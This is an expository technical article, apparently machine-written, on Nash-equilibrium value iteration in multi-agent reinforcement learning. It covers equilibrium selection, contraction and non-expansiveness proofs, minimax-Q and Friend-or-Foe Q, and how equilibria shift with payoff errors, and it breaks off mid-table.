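# Nash-equilibrium value iteration in multi-agent learning: equilibrium selection, non-expansiveness and the reliability of learned joint policies

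## Markov games and the equilibrium backup

Nash-equilibrium value iteration is a family of methods for computing how several decision-makers should act when their choices affect one another over time. It combines reinforcement learning, which estimates from rewards how much each situation is worth in the long run, with the game-theoretic concept of an equilibrium, roughly a way of playing that no player has reason to abandon alone. The methods treat each situation as a small game, solve that game for an equilibrium, and use the players' payoffs at that equilibrium as the situation's value.

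The setting is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for two players with opposed interests. Rawat (2026) recounts in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that Fink and Takahashi extended it in 1964 to any number of players with any mix of interests, and that Littman proposed the first learning algorithm for it in 1994.

### The model

A Markov game consists of a set of states, a set of players, and a set of actions for each player. At every step, the players see the current state s and choose their actions simultaneously, forming the joint action a. Together, s and a determine the reward R_i(s,a) that each player i receives and the probability P(s'|s,a) that the next state is s'. The game is called "Markov" because earlier history affects neither. A Markov game with one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement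 learning, and one with a single state is a repeated matrix game.

A two-player game is zero-sum if the players' rewards always sum to zero, and a game is common-payoff if all players always receive the same reward. General-sum games need not meet either condition, and they include most situations where players have both shared and conflicting interests.

A joint policy gives the action probabilities of all players in every state. It is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts such policies with general ones, which may depend on the whole history. The difference matters more with several players than with one, because a history-dependent policy can punish a rival for an action taken ten steps ago, while a stationary policy can do so only if the state records that action.

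Players care about their total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now, and a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 10. Some models have no discount and end play after a fixed number of steps, so the value of a state depends on how many steps remain.

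Given a joint policy, the state value V_i(s) is player i's expected discounted total reward from state s onward. The joint-action value, or Q-value, Q_i(s,a) is the same total if the players first choose the joint action a and then follow the policy. The stage game at s is the payoff table that lists every player's Q-value for each joint action.

### Three notions of equilibrium

Suppose two warehouse robots reach a narrow doorway at the same moment, and the run ends after they act. Each can go or wait. The first number in each cell is robot 1's payoff, and the second is robot 2's.

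| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 0, 0 | 10, 6 |
| Robot 1 waits | 6, 10 | 4, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. "Robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits" is one, because robot 1 would drop from 10 to 4 by waiting and robot 2 from 6 to 0 by going. The reverse, "robot 1 waits, robot 2 goes", is another. In a third, each robot tosses its own coin and goes half the time. Going and waiting then both earn 5 on average, so neither robot gains by changing its odds, although both would earn more in either of the other two equilibria.

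A correlated equilibrium adds a mediator, something like a traffic light. The mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Here the mediator could toss one fair coin to decide which robot goes. Each robot knows the other was told the opposite, so both obey and each earns 8 on average. The robots cannot achieve this by tossing separate coins, because sometimes both would go or both would wait.

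In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to deviate before hearing its recommendation. This differs from a correlated equilibrium only when some player has more than two actions, so the doorway game can't show the difference. Suppose instead that two players each choose A, B or C. Matching on A or on B gives each player 3, matching on C gives each −3, A against B gives each −3, and C against A or B gives each 0. A mediator recommends AA, BB or CC with equal probability, so following the recommendations gives each player an expected payoff of 1. Committing in advance to A or B would give 0, and committing to C would give −1, so neither player gains by deviating beforehand. But a player who has heard "C" can raise its payoff from −3 to 0 by switching to A. The distribution is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium.

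Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The two looser kinds are easier to compute than Nash equilibria because each is defined by linear inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. Rawat cites the 2009 result of Daskalakis and colleagues that computing Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete, which computer scientists read as strong evidence that no fast general method exists.

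All three definitions carry over to a Markov game, with policies in place of single actions. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* (2020) states the standard theorem that every Markov game has at least one Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. The theorem holds for finitely many states and actions with discounting, and it does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique.

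### From the maximum to an equilibrium

With a single player, value iteration starts from any guess at the state values and repeatedly applies

V(s) ← max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

where the sum runs over next states s'. Each sweep over the states shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ, so at γ = 0.9 about 22 sweeps cut it tenfold. Once the values have settled, the player acts optimally by taking a maximising action in every state.

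Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning does without them and uses experience. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s', the learner moves one table entry part of the way toward what it has just seen:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a' of Q(s',a') ]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves a table entry toward its target. For a finite decision process with bounded rewards, Ding gives the usual conditions for the table to converge to the correct values: the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink, but not too fast.

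Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show what happens to this rule when there are other players. The simplest extension gives each player a table over its own actions and treats the other players as part of the environment. But the value of going through the doorway depends on what the other robot does, so a table over one player's own actions has no stable value to record. A table over joint actions fixes this, but a player can't choose the best entry in that table because it controls only its own part of the joint action. Something has to replace the max in the value of the next state, and much of the literature that Shoham and colleagues survey consists of different proposals for that replacement: a worst-case value, a best reply to the opponents' past behaviour, or the payoff at a Nash or correlated equilibrium.

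With an equilibrium in the slot, the update becomes the equilibrium backup:

Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V_i(s')

Here V_i(s') is player i's expected payoff at the selected equilibrium of the stage game Q(s'). In the single-player rule, several actions may tie for the maximum, but the value is the same whichever one the player chooses. Equilibria of the same stage game can have different payoffs. The three Nash equilibria at the doorway, for example, give robot 1 payoffs of 10, 6 and 5. The stage game alone therefore does not determine the value, and the algorithm also needs a selector, a rule that picks one equilibrium from each stage game. Every implementation has a selector, even if it is only the order in which the solver searches.

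Shoham and colleagues object that even if one could single out an equilibrium of each stage game, the players are in an extended game, not a stage game. The stage-game payoffs partly answer this objection because they include the expected value of later play as well as the immediate reward. Suppose the backup has reached a fixed point, so that another round changes nothing, and all players use the selected Nash equilibrium in every state. If everyone but player i keeps their policy fixed, player i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. No action improves on player i's equilibrium payoff in any stage game, so player i's values satisfy the single-player value-iteration equation for that process. They are therefore the best player i can achieve by any policy, stationary or not. The same holds for every other player, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium of the whole Markov game.

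The argument resolves only part of the objection. It applies only once the updates have converged, and it does not guarantee that they will. It also covers only stationary equilibria, so it excludes cooperation sustained by threats that depend on past conduct, unless the states record that conduct.

### Learning from samples

The sampled form of the backup is Nash Q-learning, or Nash-Q, which Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, developed and proved to converge under restrictions on the stage games that arise during learning. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), a study of a board game in which seven players move simultaneously, has a clean statement of the rule. After the players choose a in state s and land in s', the algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium σ of the stage game at s' and sets

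Q_i(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s,a) + α [ r_i + γ Σ σ(a') Q_i(s',a') ]

The sum now runs over joint actions a' at s', and σ(a') is the product of the players' separate probabilities. Apart from σ, the update is the same as in Q-learning and changes only the entry for the state and joint action that just occurred.

A learner needs more information than in Q-learning. It must observe every player's actions to know which joint entry to update, and every player's rewards to find an equilibrium, so it keeps a Q-table for each player. Rawat notes that storage grows exponentially with the number of players. With five actions each, two players need two tables of 25 entries per state, while six players need six tables of 15,625 entries per state. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* keeps the equilibrium computation but replaces the joint-action table with a learned function of the state.

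*Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* (2024) makes explicit that each player solves the stage game built from its own estimates of everyone's Q-values, which the compact formula does not show. If all the players start from the same tables, see the same data and use the same learning rates, their estimates can stay identical. Even then, two players may pick different equilibria of the same stage game.

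### One backup in numbers

Put the two robots one step earlier, in a corridor. If both approach the doorway, each earns 1 for making progress. With probability 0.8 they arrive together and face the doorway game above; with probability 0.2 a supervisor stops the run, which is worth nothing further. The discount factor is 0.9. The backup for robot 1 is then

Q_1(corridor, both approach) = 1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × V_1(doorway) + 0.2 × 0)

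and robot 2's has the same form. Everything in it is settled except V_1(doorway), which depends on the selector.

| Equilibrium selected at the doorway | Doorway values (robot 1, robot 2) | Corridor Q-values (robot 1, robot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits | 10, 6 | 8.20, 5.32 |
| Robot 1 waits, robot 2 goes | 6, 10 | 5.32, 8.20 |
| Each goes with probability ½ | 5, 5 | 4.60, 4.60 |
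| A mediator's coin decides who goes | 8, 8 | 6.76, 6.76 |

The rewards and transitions are the same in every row, but the selector at the doorway can also change behaviour in the corridor. Suppose robot 1 can instead take a detour worth 7 to it whatever robot 2 does. If robot 2 approaches and the selector favours robot 1 at the doorway, robot 1 should approach too, because approaching is worth 8.20 to it. Under any of the other three rows, robot 1 should take the detour, and the robots never meet.

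The sampled rule reaches the same values more slowly. Suppose robot 1's current estimate for "both approach" is 5, the learning rate is 0.1, and the selector favours robot 1. If the robots reach the doorway, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and the estimate rises to 5.5. If the supervisor stops the run, the target is 1 and the estimate falls to 4.6. The average target is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, the same value the full backup gives.

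If each robot runs its own copy of the algorithm, with a selector that favours that robot, each copy assigns its own robot a corridor value of 8.20. These values total 16.40, but the two robots can earn at most 13.52 between them after approaching. When they arrive at the doorway, both go and both get nothing. Shoham and colleagues conclude more generally that when there are several optimal equilibria, the players need an oracle to coordinate their choices, and they ask why one would then use learning for coordination at all.

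Equilibrium selectors also appear in ordinary experiments, where they are easy to overlook. Rawat simulates two firms that choose whole-number outputs, in a game with three pure equilibria, (2, 4), (3, 3) and (4, 2). The simulation's Nash-Q code chooses the equilibrium with the highest joint profit, which Rawat acknowledges is different from Hu and Wellman's rule, and Rawat reports that it selects (3, 3). But with the stated demand and costs, joint profit is 18 at all three equilibria, so some tie-break in the code must decide between them.

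### Three kinds of reliability

A person who intends to use a learned joint policy may want any of three things from it, and the doorway is enough to show that they come apart. (Leave out the detour from here on.)

Values are stable when they stop changing as training continues. The two self-favouring robots have stable values, since each robot's table can settle at 8.20 for that robot, but the robots collide when they act on these tables.

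The exploitability of a joint policy is the most that any player could gain by deviating alone, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. The colliding robots have an exploitability of 6 at the doorway, since either would get 6 instead of 0 by waiting. For two-player zero-sum games, Ding uses the sum of the most that each player could gain. Computing either quantity exactly requires a best response, which is infeasible to find in large games, so in video-game experiments Ding trains new opponents to beat the learned policy. This test can only reveal weaknesses that the trained opponents find.

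Exploitability can be zero even if the values never converge. Suppose both robots share a selector that favours robot 1 on odd-numbered rounds of full backups and robot 2 on even-numbered ones. Robot 1's corridor value then alternates between 8.20 and 5.32 throughout training. Yet the robots are at an exact equilibrium at the doorway in every round, so neither can gain by deviating.

The remaining kind of reliability is getting the same joint policy when training is repeated or partners are swapped. Suppose one training run uses a selector that always favours robot 1, and a second run uses one that always favours robot 2. Both runs have stable values and zero exploitability. But if robot 1 from the first run is paired with robot 2 from the second, they collide and get 0 each. The other two robots, paired together, both wait and get 4 each. Researchers call this kind of test cross-play. Measuring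 exploitability within either run would not reveal the problem, because exploitability holds the partner's policy fixed, and here the partner changed.

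## Games in which the backup is non-expansive

The corridor's value depended on the selector because the three equilibria at the doorway gave robot 1 different payoffs. In a two-player zero-sum stage game, all Nash equilibria give player 1 the same expected payoff, so every selector that returns one of them produces the same backup. Equilibria of a common-payoff game can differ in payoff, but at least one achieves the highest payoff in the table, and all the players prefer it to those with lower payoffs.

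A single natural choice of value for each stage game is not quite enough for convergence. The stage-game payoffs are estimates that change from round to round, so the value must also change by no more than the payoffs do.

### From one backup to a fixed point

The distance between two sets of state values V and W is the largest gap between them in any state. This is the maximum norm, ‖V − W‖ = max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|. The distance between two payoff tables is the largest gap in any cell. A map is non-expansive if its outputs are never further apart than its inputs. It is a contraction with factor γ < 1 if its outputs are at most γ times as far apart as its inputs.

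Let val be any rule that turns a stage game into a single number. One full round of backups is then the map T, with

(TV)(s) = val[ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ]

where the square brackets hold a table with one cell for each joint action a. In a zero-sum game, R and V are player 1's rewards and values. If val is the equilibrium payoff of the zero-sum stage game, T is the operator that Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, introduced along with the model.

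Now take two guesses V and W that are a distance d apart. In each cell of a stage game, the sum over next states is a weighted average, and a weighted average of gaps no larger than d is itself no larger than d. Multiplying by γ reduces the gap to at most γd. Adding the reward changes nothing, because both tables receive the same reward. The two stage games therefore differ by at most γd in every cell. If val is non-expansive, their values also differ by at most γd, and so

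‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ ‖V − W‖.

Convergence follows from this inequality alone. There can't be two fixed points, because T would leave the distance between them unchanged while also shrinking it. There is at least one, because each round changes the values by at most γ times as much as the round before. The changes still to come add up to a finite amount that goes to zero, so the values settle, and another round leaves the limit V* where it is. Comparing V* with the values V_k after k rounds gives

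‖V_k − V*‖ ≤ γ^k ‖V_0 − V*‖.

The error shrinks at the same rate as for a single player. Cutting it tenfold takes about 22 rounds with γ = 0.9 and about 230 with γ = 0.99.

The inequality also gives a stopping test that doesn't require knowing V*. The residual of V is ‖TV − V‖, the size of the change that one more round would make. The distance from V to V* is at most the residual plus γ times that distance, so it is at most the residual divided by 1 − γ.

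Shapley's own model has no discount factor. Instead, play ends at each step with some probability. *Lecture 1*, a set of teaching notes on Shapley's paper, shows that if the smallest stopping probability is s and no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, the expected total is at most M + (1 − s)M + (1 − s)²M + …, which is M/s. The survival probability 1 − s plays the same role as γ. Without discounting or stopping, this factor is 1 and the argument fails. Zero-sum games still have a value in that case. Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018), in *A formula for the value of a stochastic game*, credit Mertens and Neyman with proving in 1982 that it exists and equals the limit of the discounted values.

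### Why the maximum and the zero-sum value qualify

Everything now rests on whether val is non-expansive. For a single player, val is the maximum over actions. Let f and g be two lists of action values, and let a be the best action in f. The maximum of g is at least g(a), so

max f − max g ≤ f(a) − g(a) ≤ max |f − g|.

Swapping f and g gives the same bound on the opposite difference. The proof holds even if the two lists have different best actions.

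The same two-line proof covers the common-payoff case if f and g list the shared payoff of each joint action. The joint action with the highest shared payoff is a Nash equilibrium, since no player can gain by deviating from it, so taking the maximum is a valid equilibrium backup. However, the proof covers only this selector. A selector that sometimes returns a worse equilibrium can make the values jump, and even when every player uses the maximum, players who break ties differently can miscoordinate.

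In a zero-sum game, let A be the table of payoffs to player 1. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. The value val(A) is the highest expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee with a mixed strategy, whatever player 2 does. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, it is also the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1. In rock, paper, scissors, the value is 0, and each player guarantees it by choosing each action with probability 1/3.

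Take a second table B of the same size. Let x be an optimal strategy for player 1 in A, and let y be an optimal strategy for player 2 in B. Write xAy for the expected payoff in A when the players use x and y. Then:

- xAy ≥ val(A), because x secures val(A) against every strategy, including y.
- xBy ≤ val(B), because y holds player 1 to val(B) whatever player 1 does, including x.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives val(A) − val(B) ≤ xAy − xBy. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the cell-by-cell differences between the tables, so it is at most the largest of them. Exchanging A and B completes the proof:

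|val(A) − val(B)| ≤ max |A − B|.

Suppose the rows of A are (2, −1) and (−1, 1), which gives the game a value of 0.2. Raising the 2 to a 3 increases the value only to 0.33, because player 2 responds by choosing the first column less often. Adding 1 to every cell increases the value by exactly 1, so the bound is tight.

The proof pairs strategies from two different games, which works because each strategy guarantees its player at least the equilibrium payoff against every opponent. A Nash strategy in a general-sum game has no such guarantee, and an arbitrarily small change in the payoff table can make the equilibrium payoff jump.

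Feng and Guo (2026), in *Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting*, apply Shapley's argument to games in which either player may also end play, the discount factor varies from state to state, and rewards may grow without limit. They measure the gap between two value functions at each state relative to a reference function of the state. If the expected size of that function grows by at most a factor m per step, and no discount factor exceeds ᾱ, then one backup multiplies the largest relative gap by at most ᾱm, which they require to be below 1. Because players can stop, the backup also cuts each value off at the payoffs for stopping. This preserves the contraction, because cutting two numbers off at the same limits never moves them further apart.

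### Errors in the backup, and shortcuts around it

Real backups are rarely exact. The solver may stop early, or the rewards and transition probabilities may come from data. Suppose every round is wrong by up to ε in each state, and let e_k be the distance from V* after k rounds. An exact round would leave an error of at most γe_k, so

e_{k+1} ≤ γ e_k + ε.

Repeating this k times gives e_k ≤ γ^k e_0 + ε(1 + γ + … + γ^{k−1}). As k grows, the first term vanishes and the sum tends to 1/(1 − γ), so the limiting error is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.05, this bound is 0.5 for γ = 0.9 and 5 for γ = 0.99.

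The bound is attainable. In a game with one state and no rewards, the correct value is 0. If every backup is too high by ε, the estimate settles where V = γV + ε, at exactly ε/(1 − γ). Errors that change from round to round may prevent the values from settling, but the long-run error is still at most ε/(1 − γ).

The guarantee covers the full backup but not every faster substitute. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed a substitute in 1969 that solves the stage games, computes the long-run value of the resulting pair of policies with both held fixed, and repeats. It can loop forever among suboptimal policies. Filar and Tolwinski published a repaired version in 1991, with a proof that it converges. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026), in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs*, show that the proof is wrong and that the repaired method can also loop, even in small zero-sum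 games. Each new policy is at least as good as the last when there is a single player, but with two opponents an improvement for one is a loss for the other, so the values can rise and fall indefinitely. Badger and colleagues add an adaptive correction step that makes the method converge, with the same worst-case complexity as value iteration.

### From full backups to samples

A learner that updates one table entry at a time, from one noisy transition, never applies T as a whole. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not at first prove that the 1994 algorithm for zero-sum games converged, "although it sure seemed like it should". He later proved it with Csaba Szepesvári.

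*A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) replaces the maximum over actions and the expectation over next states in the single-player equation with general operators that summarise values. If both operators are non-expansive and γ is below 1, the equation has a unique solution, by the argument above. The resulting family, generalised Markov decision processes, contains ordinary decision processes, zero-sum Markov games, and risk-averse models that count only the worst possible next state.

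The maximum, minimum, mean and median are all non-expansive, but the Boltzmann average, which weights each action's value by the exponential of that value, is not. With action values of 2 and 0, it equals 1.76. Increasing the higher value from 2 to 3 raises the average by 1.10, to 2.86, because the better action gains weight as well as value. The general convergence guarantee therefore no longer holds, although a learner using the Boltzmann average can still converge if γ is small enough to offset the expansion.

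For sampled learning, Littman and Szepesvári split the problem into two parts. First, suppose every update used the correct values of the next state. Each target would then be a noisy but unbiased measurement of the correct entry, and averaging these targets with suitably shrinking learning rates converges by a theorem of Robbins and Monro. The second part accounts for the fact that the next state's values are estimates. If no entry is wrong by more than d, a non-expansive val is wrong by at most d at the next state, so the discounted target is biased by at most γd. Once the learner has updated every entry often enough, the largest error is close to γd or below it, and the same argument then applies to this smaller error.

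Their theorem makes this precise with two quantities for each update. G is the weight on the old entry, and F is the most by which an error in the next state's values can affect the new one. The theorem requires that F ≤ γ(1 − G) and that the product of the successive G's go to zero, so that the initial guess eventually stops affecting the result. In Q-learning with learning rate α, G is 1 − α and F is γα, so the first condition holds with equality. Szepesvári and Littman (1999), in *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, explain that in practice one can prove that a complicated learner with scattered updates converges by checking a simpler one that updates everything at once.

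### Minimax-Q on a small soccer field

*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* presents minimax-Q, the algorithm that Littman had been unable to prove convergent. It keeps a table Q(s,a,o) over the learner's action a and the opponent's action o. After each step, it moves the relevant entry toward r + γV(s'). It then solves a linear program for s, the state it has just left, to find the action probabilities π(a) that maximize v subject to Σ π(a) Q(s,a,o) ≥ v for every opponent action o. These probabilities become the policy at s, and v becomes V(s). Since v is the zero-sum value of the table at s, the convergence theorem applies.

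Littman tested minimax-Q on a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. A player who tries to enter the other's square loses the ball, so a defender who can predict the attacker's move can block it forever, and the attacker has to randomise. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, for a million steps each. One policy of each kind trained against a random opponent, and the other against a second learner of the same design. Littman then froze each policy and trained a new Q-learning challenger to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won.

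| Learning rule and training opponent | Against a random player | Against a hand-built player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random player | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, another learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random player | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, another learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The first column does not distinguish the policies, and the second is misleading. The policy with the best score against the hand-built player had by chance found a perfect defence against that player, yet it never scored against its challenger. Q-learning looks for a deterministic policy, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

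An optimal policy would have broken even against any challenger, so the minimax-Q policies were still exploitable after a million steps. The theorem guarantees convergence only in the limit and doesn't specify how many steps are needed. It also requires the learner to try every joint action in every state infinitely often, which the learner can't ensure alone. In the retrospective, Littman accepts the criticism that an uncooperative training opponent may keep minimax-Q in a small part of the game, and that minimax-Q may then play very badly elsewhere.

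### Friend-or-Foe Q

Both non-expansive operators can also be used in games that are neither zero-sum nor common-payoff. *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) describes an algorithm in which the learner treats each other player as either a friend, who will help to maximise the learner's payoff, or a foe, who will try to minimise it. With one other player, the learner backs up the maximum over joint actions if that player is a friend, and the zero-sum value of its own payoff table if that player is a foe. It does not need to estimate the other player's rewards. Because both operators are non-expansive, the learner's values converge in any general-sum game under the usual sampling conditions.

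Those values do not necessarily describe what will happen. If each robot at the doorway classes the other as a friend, each expects 10 from going, so both go and collide, as the robots with self-favouring selectors did.

If each robot classes the other as a foe, it maximizes the payoff it can guarantee itself. Going pays 0 if the other robot goes and 10 if it waits, while waiting pays 6 and 4 respectively. The best guarantee comes from going with probability 1/6, which earns 5 on average whatever the other robot does. But if both robots do this, either could earn 8.33 by always going instead, so the joint policy has an exploitability of 3.33. The foe values are stable and correct as guarantees, but they are not the values of an equilibrium of the robots' actual game.

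### Stable values with unstable strategies

Non-expansiveness concerns the value of a stage game, not the strategies that achieve it. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) gives about the smallest possible example. The cells are payoffs to player 1, and ε is a small positive number.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
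|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0 | ε |
| Player 1 plays B | −ε | 0 |

A is better than B for both players whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to play A. Reversing the sign of every payoff changes each one by at most 2ε, but the only equilibrium is then for both to play B. However small ε is, each player switches from playing A with certainty to playing B with certainty. When ε = 0, every strategy is optimal.

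The value is 0 throughout. Both tables are skew-symmetric, so swapping the players' roles only reverses the sign of the payoffs. Both players can therefore secure the same amount, and in a zero-sum game the two amounts must sum to 0. If a learner's estimates hover around the tie, its values can stay constant while its policy switches back and forth.

The switching hardly affects the guaranteed payoff. If player 1 keeps playing A after the signs reverse, its worst-case payoff is −ε instead of 0. More generally, suppose strategy x is optimal in table A and no cell of table B differs from the same cell of A by more than δ. Then x guarantees at least val(A) − δ in B. Since val(A) is within δ of val(B), the outdated strategy guarantees at most 2δ less than an optimal strategy for B.

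Badger and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for a whole zero-sum Markov game. For any state values, if both players use optimal strategies for the stage games those values define as their stationary policies, neither can gain more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the residual by deviating. With γ = 0.9 and a residual of 0.01, the bound is 0.18. It holds for whichever optimal strategies the solver returns, so a policy that switches strategies between two rounds late in training is nearly unexploitable both before and after the switch.

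Pairing policies from different training runs is equally safe here. Suppose player 1's policy from one run guarantees at least the game's value minus 0.1, and player 2's policy from another run holds player 1 to at most the value plus 0.1. When these two policies play each other, player 1's expected payoff is within 0.1 of the value, even if the two runs never produced similar behaviour.

The choice of equilibrium can still affect the payoff against an opponent who makes mistakes. If the rows of a payoff table are (0, 10) and (0, 0), both rows guarantee player 1 the value of 0, but only the first gives player 1 more when player 2 mistakenly picks the second column.

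In some applications, the strategy itself is also the result. Ma and colleagues rank AI models from human preferences using a zero-sum game in which each player picks a model and wins by the margin by which people prefer it to the other player's. The winners for a given prompt are the models that the equilibrium strategy plays with positive probability. If the equilibrium switches from model A to model B, the reported winner changes, however slight the preference between them. They therefore add a strongly convex penalty to the game, which makes the equilibrium unique and ensures that it moves by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the payoffs.

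## Why equilibrium payoffs and policies jump in general-sum games

In a zero-sum stage game, a small error in the payoffs can switch the equilibrium strategies, but it can't move the value by more than the error. In a general-sum game, an error of 0.001 in one cell can move a player's equilibrium payoff by 1 or more, and a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks that jump by only 10%. A different equilibrium selector would avoid some of these jumps, but others happen whichever equilibrium the selector picks.

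### What survives a small change in the payoffs

Suppose the payoffs of a sequence of games converge to those of a limit game. If a sequence of equilibria, one from each game, also converges, its limit is an equilibrium of the limit game. This is because, in an equilibrium, each player's payoff is at least as high as any deviation would give it. Both sides of this inequality vary continuously with the payoffs and strategies, so if it holds throughout the sequence, it also holds in the limit. Feinstein (2020), in *Continuity and sensitivity analysis of parameterized Nash games*, proves this result for a broad class of games, and *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) notes that correlated equilibria have the same property for the same reason.

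Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, study games whose payoffs an analyst can only estimate by running a noisy simulator. They show that if no payoff differs by more than ε between the true game and the estimated one, then in any equilibrium of one game, no player can gain more than 2ε by deviating in the other. The bound is 2ε because the payoff from deviating may be up to ε higher in the other game, and the payoff from not deviating up to ε lower.

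If each player would lose more than 2ε by deviating from an equilibrium, it remains an exact equilibrium despite payoff errors of up to ε. At the doorway, each robot would lose 6 by deviating from "robot 1 goes, robot 2 waits", so that joint action would still be an equilibrium even if every payoff in the table were wrong by almost 3. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) extends the argument from exploitability to other quantities, including several measures of the players' total welfare. For a fixed set of strategies, each of these quantities changes by at most a constant multiple of the payoff error.

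A small change in the payoffs can add or remove equilibria. In an example from Feinstein, two players choose numbers y₁ and y₂ between 0 and 1. Player 1's payoff is y₁(2xy₂ − y₁) and player 2's is y₂(2y₁ − y₂), where x is a parameter. Player 1's best reply is xy₂, capped at 1, and player 2's is y₁.

| Parameter | Equilibria (y₁, y₂) |
|---|---|
| x below 1 | (0, 0) |
| x equal to 1 | every pair of equal numbers |
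| x above 1 | (0, 0) and (1, 1) |

At x = 1, the pair (0.5, 0.5) is an equilibrium, but no game with x slightly above or below 1 has an equilibrium near it. This is consistent with the result about limits. Equilibria of nearby games can only converge to equilibria of the limit game, but the limit game may also have equilibria that they don't approach.

The same example shows that a pair of strategies can be nearly unexploitable yet far from any equilibrium. At x = 0.99, the only equilibrium is (0, 0), where both players earn 0. But if both choose 1, player 1 earns 0.98 and could gain only 0.0001 by deviating, while player 2 earns 1 and could gain nothing. The 2011 paper *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* makes the general point that an approximate equilibrium need not have an exact one nearby.

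Someone who has only estimated payoffs should therefore look for approximate equilibria as well as exact ones. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues prove that the set of 2ε-equilibria of the estimated game contains every exact equilibrium of the true game, and that its members are at worst 4ε-equilibria of the true game. Feinstein proves that as the payoffs converge and the tolerance then shrinks to zero, the approximate equilibria recover the full set of equilibria of the limiting game, including points like (0.5, 0.5) that the exact equilibria of neighbouring games miss.

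An equilibrium backup, however, keeps only one equilibrium from each stage game.

### A policy jump without a value jump

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the instability of Nash equilibria with a coordination game. Both players receive the same payoff, and α is positive.

| | Player 2 plays 1 | Player 2 plays 2 |
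|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays 2 | 0 | α |

The game has three equilibria: both players play 1, both play 2, or each plays 1 with probability α/(1 + α) and earns α/(1 + α) on average. A selector that picks the best equilibrium has both players play 1 when α is below 1 and both play 2 when α is above 1.

Moving α from 0.99 to 1.01 changes one payoff by 0.02. Each player switches from always playing 1 to always playing 2, so the probabilities of those two actions each change by 1, for a total change of 2. This is 100 times the change in the payoff. Gonzales and colleagues compare α = 1 − ε with α = 1 + ε and get a ratio of 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no fixed multiple of the payoff error can bound the change in the policy.

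The value, however, changes continuously. It equals max(1, α), which rises from 1 to 1.01 over the same interval. The backup is non-expansive in this common-payoff case, so value iteration converges even if estimation errors keep switching the policy.

Stable values do not ensure coordination if the players compute their policies separately. Suppose player 1 estimates α at 0.99 and player 2 estimates it at 1.01. Each expects to earn about 1, but player 1 plays 1, player 2 plays 2, and both earn 0. This game lacks the guarantee that makes mismatched solutions safe in zero-sum games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes the same point about treating a common-payoff game as a single-agent problem over joint actions. The conversion preserves the optimal value but loses information about which of several optimal joint actions each player will select.

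### Multiplicity or the selection rule?

The example Gonzales and colleagues give doesn't support their claim that this instability is "a consequence of equilibrium multiplicity itself" rather than of a particular selection rule. A selector that always has both players play 1 picks an equilibrium for every positive α, since a player who deviates gets 0 instead of 1. The policy never changes, and the value is always 1. Always playing 2 also gives a constant policy, with value α. Even the mixed equilibrium changes smoothly, since the probability α/(1 + α) never changes faster than α does.

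The game has three equilibria for every positive α, and following any one of them as α changes produces no jump. The jump comes from the rule that switches to whichever equilibrium is better. The calculation proves that this rule's sensitivity has no finite bound, but it doesn't show the same for other selectors.

A wider family of games comes closer to what Gonzales and colleagues want. In these games, both players again receive the same payoffs, which are t and 1 − t on the diagonal and zero elsewhere.

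| Value of t | Equilibria |
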